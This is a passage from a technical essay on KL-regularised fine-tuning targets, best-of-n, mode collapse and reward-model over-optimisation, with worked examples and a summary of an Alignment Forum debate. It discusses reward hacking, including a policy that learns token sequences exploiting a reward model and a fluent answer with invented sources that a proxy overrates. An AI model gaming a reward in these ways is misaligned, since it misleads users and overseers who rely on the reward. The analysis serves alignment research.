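$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

A pass rate of 90% requires $\beta \approx 0.23$ if $p$ is 10%, and $\beta \approx 0.45$ if $p$ is 50%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the pass rate and calculating $\beta$ from it.

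Real runs often do worse than this target. A common test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large $k$, sometimes to below the reference model's. The Gibbs target's pass rate on every prompt is at least as high as the reference model's, and so is its pass@k. A run whose pass@k falls below the reference model's has therefore missed the target. For example, if the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@100 is 63%, and a trained model can fall below that only by becoming less likely to solve the problem.

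### Why training loses correct answers

Gradient ascent can favour answers simply because they are already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with one adjustable score per answer, where the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. Gradient ascent on expected reward then gives

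$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \pi(y_1)A(y_1) - \pi(y_2)A(y_2)$$

where $A(y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the policy's average reward. If two correct answers have the same reward, they have the same advantage, but the likelier one gets the larger update.

Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and one wrong answer has the remaining 70%. Solving the equations shows that the first correct answer is six times as likely as the second when the pass rate reaches 93%, and 26 times as likely when it reaches 99.7%. Conditioning the reference model on correctness would keep the ratio at two to one.

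The expected-reward objective has the same value however probability is divided among correct answers, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they blame it for collapse and say that collapse follows under any optimisation algorithm. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider an ideal update that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. This update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The drift in the example comes from applying ordinary gradient ascent to the scores.

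Sinha and colleagues propose a correction that divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the sampled group. In their simplified model, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, which is neither the argmax target nor the Gibbs target. An outcome with twice the reward becomes twice as likely. In a grid-navigation task with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found all four and reduced the total error in the outcome probabilities from 0.028 to 0.003. The new target depends on the zero point of the reward, since adding 10 to every reward would make the probabilities nearly uniform.

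Random sampling can also reduce the variety of a model's responses, even when the average update is zero. Huang and colleagues study self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples and every response gets a reward of 1. On average, no response gains or loses probability to first order, but each batch contains some responses and not others, and the resulting changes accumulate. They prove that the model's expected entropy falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. The same proof applies if every response gets a reward of −1, which tends to make the most likely responses less likely, so reinforcement of common answers is not the only cause of collapse.

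The network may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman built a small example with three possible tokens and sequences of length three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first directly. To be correct every time, the policy must use each middle token after only one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences.

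As the penalty became weaker, the trained policy concentrated on three sequences. Together they had 97% of the probability at $\beta = 0.2$, and a single sequence had 97% at $\beta = 0.1$. Dymetman attributes this to the policy being unable to match its target, but that is only part of the explanation. Keeping all three sequences in the reference model's proportions would have been just as accurate, with a smaller KL divergence, so the last step towards a single sequence must come from the optimiser. Dymetman also found collapse with a policy that could represent the target exactly. Starting from the solution for a stronger penalty greatly reduced this collapse, which again suggests that the path training takes affects the result.

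### Preserving variety during training

A KL penalty protects variety but also limits the pass rate. Huang and colleagues separate the two effects with a conditional KL penalty, which applies only to correct responses. For each correct response, the method calculates $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and subtracts the average over the correct responses in the group. There is no penalty if all of them have become ten times as likely as under the reference model, but if one has gained much more than the others, the penalty lowers its probability.

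In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, a conditional penalty with weight 1 preserved variety among correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3 and gave consistently higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the training data, models without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on a much harder set.

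Huang and colleagues also show why falling entropy alone is poor evidence of mode collapse. In their experiments, incorrect responses had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the entropy were 200 nats among incorrect responses and 50 among correct ones, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would reduce the overall entropy from about 170 nats to about 80, with no change in the variety among correct responses.

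In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study the loss of whole strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. Under assumptions about the learning rate and response length, they prove that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on one strategy per prompt with high probability. They also argue that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$.

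That second result treats each strategy as having a single reward, but a penalty over whole responses behaves differently. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, one correct 90% of the time and the other 60%. If the reward of a strategy is its success rate, a weak penalty on the choice of strategy would let the first displace the second completely. But at small $\beta$, the Gibbs target over whole responses removes only the incorrect ones, so the first strategy ends up only 1.5 times as likely as the second. In the experiments, GRPO with a KL penalty still eventually lost accuracy abruptly, as did the four other recipes that Huang, Xu and Li tested. Since accuracy fell, these runs had not reached the optimum of their objective.

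Mesh Learning prompts the model with different solution methods during training and balances progress between them. It improved on the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead attribute mode collapse to the reverse KL. They argue that reward maximisation without an entropy bonus minimises the reverse KL to a target with all its probability on the highest-reward response, and that the reverse KL is mode seeking. But the forward KL to such a target has the same minimum, so the direction of the divergence cannot cause the collapse. With pass-or-fail rewards, many responses tie for the highest reward, so the target in their argument is no longer a single response.

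DMPO adds a second loss to GRPO. Within each sampled group, it sets target probabilities proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature, and penalises the squared difference between these and the policy's relative preferences. On a set of difficult optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. DMPO changes both the target and the loss, and it uses a squared error in place of the forward KL, so these results do not show that reversing the KL divergence caused the gains.

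## What each target does with an imperfect reward

When the reward is only a proxy, getting closer to a target can make responses worse. Suppose that D in the four-response example is a fluent answer with invented sources. The reward model still gives it a reward of 3, but its true quality is −3. The other three responses have true qualities equal to their rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model then has an expected true quality of 0.45.

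The table shows what happens as each method optimises the reward more strongly. Its two halves are separate, so settings in the same row do not correspond.

| Gibbs target, α | True quality | Best-of-n, n | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.15 | 0.46 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −1.35 | 16 | −0.83 |
| 5 | −2.90 | 64 | −2.81 |
| ∞ | −3.00 | ∞ | −3.00 |

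The proxy reward rises throughout both halves, so everything after each peak is over-optimisation. The argmax target always gives the worst response.

For the Gibbs target, we can say exactly where the peak is. If $q(y)$ is the true quality of response $y$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(q, r)$$

True quality improves as long as it covaries positively with the proxy among the responses the target currently produces. The covariance is 0.11 under the reference model and falls to zero near $\alpha = 0.15$ because D has become more common.

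With best-of-n, drawing more samples also optimises the reward more strongly, so a developer who uses spare computing power to increase n from 3 to 64 goes from the best setting in the table to nearly the worst possible result. Soft best-of-n with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.15 instead settles at a true quality of 0.46 as the number of draws grows. This helps only if $\alpha$ is chosen well. At $\alpha = 2$, expected true quality falls from 0.45 with a single draw to −1.35 with a very large number of draws.

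### Comparing the targets at the same KL divergence

A fairer test of the targets themselves is to compare them at the same distance from the reference model.

| n | KL from the reference model | True quality, best-of-n | True quality, Gibbs target with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 1.70 | −0.83 | −1.41 |
| 64 | 2.79 | −2.81 | −2.82 |

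Best-of-n does better here than the Gibbs target at low divergences, and the gap almost disappears at high ones. The Gibbs target gives D extra weight for its lead in reward, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking.

A smaller lead reverses the result. If D's proxy reward were 2.1, the ranking would be the same and best-of-4 would still have a true quality of 0.60, but the Gibbs target with the same divergence would have 0.65. Which target is more robust therefore depends on whether a large lead in proxy reward is good evidence of quality or a sign of error.

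### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with their synthetic gold reward. They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold reward:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The curve was chosen using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results at 60,000 draws well.

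In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. These results don't show how the Gibbs target compares with best-of-n. No policy earns more proxy reward than the Gibbs target at a given divergence, so a training run that earns less than best-of-n at the same divergence must be far from that target. Most of the runs also had no KL penalty. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting either reward.

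They also tested KL penalties of different strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that methods that train no separate reward model still over-optimise, and it extends the reinforcement learning curve to them. With GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

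The September 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues comes closer to comparing the two targets. They collected 8,192 responses from the reference model for each of 128 test prompts. They applied best-of-n to this pool and, separately, weighted its responses by $e^{\alpha r}$, which approximates the Gibbs target. They repeated this with proxy models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold reward each method reached at any setting.

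For both methods, this peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in the peaks that the fitted curve explains. In the noisy case, a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

| Proxy model | Labels | Best-of-n | Gibbs weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
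| 1.7 billion parameters | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion parameters | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The two methods benefit from extra data in much the same way. But a similar fit does not mean that their peaks are equally high, and the study does not report them at matched KL divergences. With a fixed pool, both methods end at the same response under maximum optimisation pressure. The form of the law is less certain for the smallest proxy, where $\ln M$ fits almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 on noiseless labels.

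Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simple model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the others. With 300,000 comparisons, a budget above about 13 nats is useless if $p = 1$, and the limit falls to about 6 nats if $p = 0.001$.

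The model explains why the gain in true reward stops growing, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the data, so the two agree on average under every policy, and optimising the proxy harder cannot reduce the true reward on average. A decline requires a reward model whose estimates differ from that expected value.

### Coverage and a third target

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built their analysis around this problem. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on responses from the reference model:

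$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[(r - q)^2\bigr]$$

In the four-response example, D's error of 6 counts only 5% of the time, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.05 \times 36 = 1.8$. A policy that gives D more often is more exposed to the error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the exposure of any policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|r - q| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

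Huang and colleagues call $C(\pi)$ the coverage coefficient. It is one for the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. For a policy that always answers D, the coefficient is 20 and the bound is $\sqrt{20 \times 1.8} = 6$, which equals D's error.

They also prove that no method can avoid this problem entirely. For any method and any $C^*$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a case in which a policy with coverage coefficient at most $C^*$ beats the method by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$ in true reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C^* = 25$, this lower bound is 0.125 points. More computation does not help, because it adds no information about the true reward.

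Best-of-n makes a response at most $n$ times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most $n$ and its exposure to error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient $C$, its shortfall in true reward is at most about

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term falls with $n$, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises, because more draws are also more likely to include a bad response that the reward model overrates.

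Even with the best $n$, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the lower bound shrinks as $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times larger than $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n comes close to the lower bound if the comparison policy makes no response much more likely than the reference model does. These are worst-case results, so best-of-n will not necessarily degrade with every reward model.

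Since the exposure to error depends on $C(\pi)$, Huang and colleagues penalise that quantity directly. The chi-squared divergence from the reference model is $\chi^2 = C(\pi) - 1$, and their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the optimum, let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[w(y)\,r(y) - \frac{\beta}{2}\bigl(w(y) - 1\bigr)^2\right]$$

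As with the KL penalty, moving a little probability between two responses that the policy gives must bring no gain at the optimum. This makes $r(y) - \beta(w(y) - 1)$ the same for all of them. Solving for $w(y)$, and setting it to zero where it would be negative, gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially, and any response with a reward below $\lambda$ disappears.

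In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the chi-squared target has $\lambda = -0.25$ and gives D a probability of 16%. Its expected true quality is 0.56, compared with 0.16 for the Gibbs target at the same KL divergence. The best setting, $\beta = 0.75$, raises this to 0.60, which is still below the 0.65 of best-of-3. A weak enough penalty fails here too, because at $\beta = 0.05$ or below the chi-squared target is identical to the argmax target and puts all its probability on D.

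The sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, draws $N$ responses to estimate $\lambda$, then uses rejection sampling with weights $w(y)$. If it accepts none of $N$ candidates, it returns one further draw from the reference model. With the right $\beta$, it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and drawing more responses never takes it below its guaranteed performance. Choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually do not know.

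Linear weights also reduce the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the chi-squared target makes no response more than 11 times as likely, whereas the Gibbs target can make one up to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely.

Huang and colleagues tested the sampler on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model, with a budget of 8,192 responses.

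| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The sampler prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the sampler, because Huang and colleagues chose its best $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n. With OASST, best-of-n improved accuracy before it declined, so a smaller $n$ would have done better. They acknowledge that many of the differences across their benchmarks are not statistically significant. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks suit best-of-n, and expect a larger gap between the methods where graders also judge the reasoning.

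### When reward errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty can also fail more completely. Write the proxy as $r = q + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the reward model's error. If true quality and error are independent under the reference model, the Gibbs weight separates into two factors:

$$e^{\alpha r} = e^{\alpha q}\,e^{\alpha \xi}$$

The second factor changes only the distribution of errors, so as long as $Z$ is finite, the true quality of the responses has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward at the same $\alpha$. The only harm is that some of the KL divergence goes into changing the errors instead of improving quality.

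Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then expected true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They acknowledge that real reward errors seem to violate the independence assumption. It also fails in the four-response example, where the only error is on the response with the highest reward.

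A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,P(r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

For any $x$, the normalising constant $Z$ is at least $e^{\alpha x}P(r > x)$. If the reward has a heavy tail, this lower bound grows without bound as $x$ increases, so $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\alpha$ and no Gibbs target exists. The KL-regularised objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

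Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can then earn as much expected proxy reward as we like while staying as close as we like to the reference model in KL divergence. For example, suppose the reference model earns a reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand gains about 15 points of expected reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability $e^{-x}$, the first change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

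If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model cannot have much higher true quality. The extra proxy reward is then almost all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but not that training would find them. They think a typical run is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case true quality might still improve.

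Methods that select high-scoring responses have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider accepting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true quality returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because almost every response that passes a very high threshold does so through an extreme error.

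In practice, limits on response length keep $Z$ finite, but a reward could still be a concern if its largest values behave like a heavy tail over the range that optimisation can reach. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normal.

They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This result is reassuring about these two models, but it is weak evidence about rewards from other sources.

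### Penalties that limit heavy tails

The chi-squared penalty is much harder to evade. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma_r\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. If $\sigma_r$ is finite, a limit on $\chi^2$ also limits the gain in proxy reward. In the example with tail $1/x^3$, the policy that cost 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million. The policy with the even smaller KL divergence has one of about 100 million.

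Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this protection to a family of penalties called Rényi divergences. For an order $a > 1$,

$$D_a(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\,\ln \sum_y \pi(y)^a\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-a}$$

This approaches the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1 and equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$ at $a = 2$. When the divergence limit is tight enough to constrain the policy, the best policy gives each response a weight proportional to

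$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\{0,\ r(y) - t\}^{1/(a-1)}$$

for some threshold $t$. At $a = 2$ this is the chi-squared target.

The bounds assume that the probability of a reward more than $x$ from zero is at most $2e^{-(x/k)^\theta}$ for some scale $k$. A normal distribution has $\theta = 2$, an exponential one has $\theta = 1$, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Under this assumption, if the Rényi divergence is at most $\Delta$, the gain in proxy reward is below a constant multiple of $(\Delta + c)^{1/\theta}$, where $c$ depends on $a$ and $\theta$. For best-of-n, the proxy reward grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$.

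Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but their bounds limit only the proxy reward. The threshold result shows that a method can have a bounded proxy reward and still lose all its gain in true quality.

In their first training experiment, they made rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the score rose and then levelled off. They saw a similar pattern when a language model learned to produce token sequences that exploited a reward model.

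All of these runs used a penalty weight of 1. The Rényi divergence of a policy is never smaller than its KL divergence, so the same weight gives a stronger penalty with Rényi than with KL. Runs with a stronger KL penalty would have helped separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. Raising rewards to a power in this way keeps their order, so it would not have changed the responses that best-of-n chooses.

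### Calibrating the pressure on the reward

Another approach keeps the target's form and uses a small amount of true-reward data to choose its settings. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. It starts with responses that have both proxy and true scores and converts the proxy scores to percentiles $u$ between 0 and 1. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, best-of-n has an expected true quality of $\int_0^1 q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

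$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds $n$ to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, it solves for the $\alpha$ at which true quality and proxy percentile have zero covariance, the same kind of condition as for the Gibbs target.

Suppose $q(u) = u - u^{20}$, so true quality rises until about the 85th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. Expected true quality is highest at $n = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ draws. It is 0.633 with either four or five draws, but only 0.157 with 100.

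Expected true quality can rise, fall and rise again as the pressure increases, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of 0.40 with one draw, 0.60 with three, 0.01 with 50 and almost 1 with 100,000. The claim holds if $q(u)$ has a single peak or trough. Otherwise, HedgeTune may find a setting that is not the best.

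One experiment used a proxy that was misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. From around 50 draws, soft best-of-n with a calibrated $\alpha$ had about 10% higher expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A second experiment used small reward models trained on preference labels. When over-optimisation occurred, calibrated soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward without the later decline. When the proxy consistently opposed the true reward, the best setting was $\alpha = 0$, which leaves the reference model unchanged.

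Wang and colleagues add a second setting, an exponent $\gamma$ on the reference model's probabilities. Their tempered and tilted target is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\alpha r(y)}$$

This is the Gibbs target with $\alpha r(y)$ replaced by $\alpha r(y) + (\gamma - 1)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the reward includes the reference model's log-probability. Setting $\gamma$ above 1 favours responses that are likely under the reference model, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model's probabilities from the target. Wang and colleagues also allow $\alpha$ to be negative, for a proxy that is worse than chance. They describe HedgeTune as essentially the special case with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha \ge 0$.

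In the four-response example, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 at $\alpha = 1$ increases the true quality from 0.01 to 0.60. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ keep growing in equal proportion, the target eventually gives only C, the best response. Tempering helps here because the response that the reward model overrates is rare. If that response were common, tempering would reduce the true quality.

Wang and colleagues chose the settings by gradient ascent on the average true reward of 200 calibration examples. They tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, using a seven-billion-parameter model and artificial proxies of varying accuracy. The baselines were 63.4% when the model sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always chose the most likely one. With $\alpha \ge 0$, accuracy fell gradually to these baselines as the proxy got worse. When the proxy's accuracy was below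 about 40%, roughly chance, a negative $\alpha$ made it useful again because its choice was more likely to be wrong.

The GSM8K experiment used a weighted combination of log-probabilities from four language models in place of the reward model. One of the four generated up to 200 candidate answers per question. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over several candidate counts.

| Model writing the candidates | One response | Sampling by calibrated score | Highest calibrated score | Strongest best-of-n baseline |
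|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Calibration improved on the strongest best-of-n baseline by one to three points for the weaker models but did not improve on it for Phi-3.5-mini. In every row, choosing the candidate with the highest calibrated score was more accurate than sampling by that score. When each question has one right answer and the score is reasonably reliable, sampling mainly adds mistakes.

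## Choosing a target and a method

Choosing the top-scoring candidate beat sampling in that last experiment, where each question had one right answer. Researchers disagree about how broadly to aim for a single best response. One of the clearest exchanges is in the Alignment Forum comments on the blog version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

### The dispute under Korbak's post

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, agreed that separating modelling from inference is useful, but argued that developers should often want a policy with zero entropy, because the best action is not random. Christiano added that if they also want variety, they should put it in the reward, and that staying close to the original model seemed more like a hack. Robert Kirk argued similarly, and suspected that developers include the KL penalty mainly because it helps optimisation.

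Another commenter doubted that people would give good enough feedback on a goal like telling the truth. In that case, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimising for bad feedback. The commenter added that we may just want a model that predicts the world well, and that a KL penalty lets us treat the feedback as specifying a conditional distribution of that model.

Korbak suggests in *All of Tomek Korbak's Comments + Replies* that web text may already reflect human knowledge and values fairly well. If so, the reward only has to adjust the distribution of that text, and the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text.

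Christiano's first premise is correct for a single response, but several attempts at the same problem are different. Suppose exactly one of two approaches will work, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the user can recognise a solution. A model that always tries the first approach succeeds 60% of the time, however many attempts it gets. If it makes two independent attempts and picks the first approach 60% of the time, it succeeds with probability

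$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.4^2 - 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.76$$

A model that remembers its first attempt and then tries the other approach always succeeds. Christiano also made this point, saying that randomness can help a model without memory, but that rewarding a model for solving the problem given its earlier failures would not lead to a zero-entropy policy anyway.

The Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$ is exactly the 60–40 split if the reference model tries both approaches equally often and the reward is the logarithm of the chance of success. With three attempts, the best mixture is about 55–45, which requires $\alpha = 1/2$. Even where randomness helps, the right amount depends on how many attempts the user will make.

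If the reward scores one response at a time, some deterministic policy always maximises it, so a reward for diversity has to score a set of responses or the whole distribution. For example, a developer could train the model to write ten stories in one output and reward the set. Even then, the optimum could be a fixed list of ten different stories, which may suit one user but gives every user the same list.

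An entropy bonus rewards the distribution instead. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, under which nonsense is as likely as good writing. Suppose $10^{100}$ of the $10^{500}$ possible 100-token texts are sensible and score 10 points more than the rest. The Gibbs target then gives sensible text an even chance only if

$$10\,\alpha = \ln 10^{400} \approx 921$$

or $\alpha \approx 92$. With a real language model as the reference, nonsense is already rare, so the reward doesn't have to do this work. I think this is the strongest reply to the charge that closeness is a hack.

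However, staying close to the reference model does not guarantee variety, because the Gibbs target keeps that model's ratios between equally good responses. If the reference model writes one of two equally good kinds of story 95% of the time, about 60% of batches of ten stories will contain only that kind. This example supports Christiano's objection, in which he asked why closeness to web text would be a good way to get ten diverse samples.

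The evidence on over-optimisation supports the worry about bad feedback, but it is a reason to limit optimisation in some way, not to use exponential weights in particular. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2022 scaling-law study, said that policies at the time moved only a little during training, so any reasonable method that controlled the change could probably work, and PPO might not even need an explicit penalty. Korbak replied that such methods still penalise KL divergence implicitly. But PPO limits the change from a recent policy, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

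Christiano also saw the KL penalty as a way to keep the model exploring and changing slowly enough for developers to update the reward model with new feedback. With continued feedback, the penalty mainly controls the speed of training. If the reward model is fixed, developers also need the penalty to determine where training should end.

The idea of a conditioned predictor is literally correct when the reward is the logarithm of a probability and $\alpha = 1$. In practice, penalties are often much weaker. At $\beta = 0.02$, the update is as strong as one from the approval of 50 independent judges.

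Even at $\alpha = 1$, the result depends on what people approve of. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are true, and people approve of 95% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. Conditioning on approval gives true answers

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. This is a modest improvement, and the target is easy to interpret, but it is still far from a model that tells the truth.

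### Agents that act over many steps

Kirk asked whether the argument still holds when a model queries a search engine or talks with a person, since it then has to respond to what it observes. Korbak answered that such a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that each may collapse to a single best action, which is arguably what one wants there. Korbak thought the disagreement was mostly about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of text.

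A long task is not in itself a reason to prefer the argmax target. Mistakes accumulate over many steps, but the Gibbs target reweights whole episodes. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time before reweighting. If a successful episode earns a reward of 1 and the agent's own choices cause all the mistakes, the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 5$ succeeds about 99% of the time.

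Chance events outside the agent's control create a more serious problem. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between a safe action, which always earns 2 points, and a gamble, which earns 10 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worse on average, at 1 point. KL-regularised reinforcement learning uses this average, because the agent can choose its action but not its luck. At $\alpha = 1$, its optimum gambles with probability

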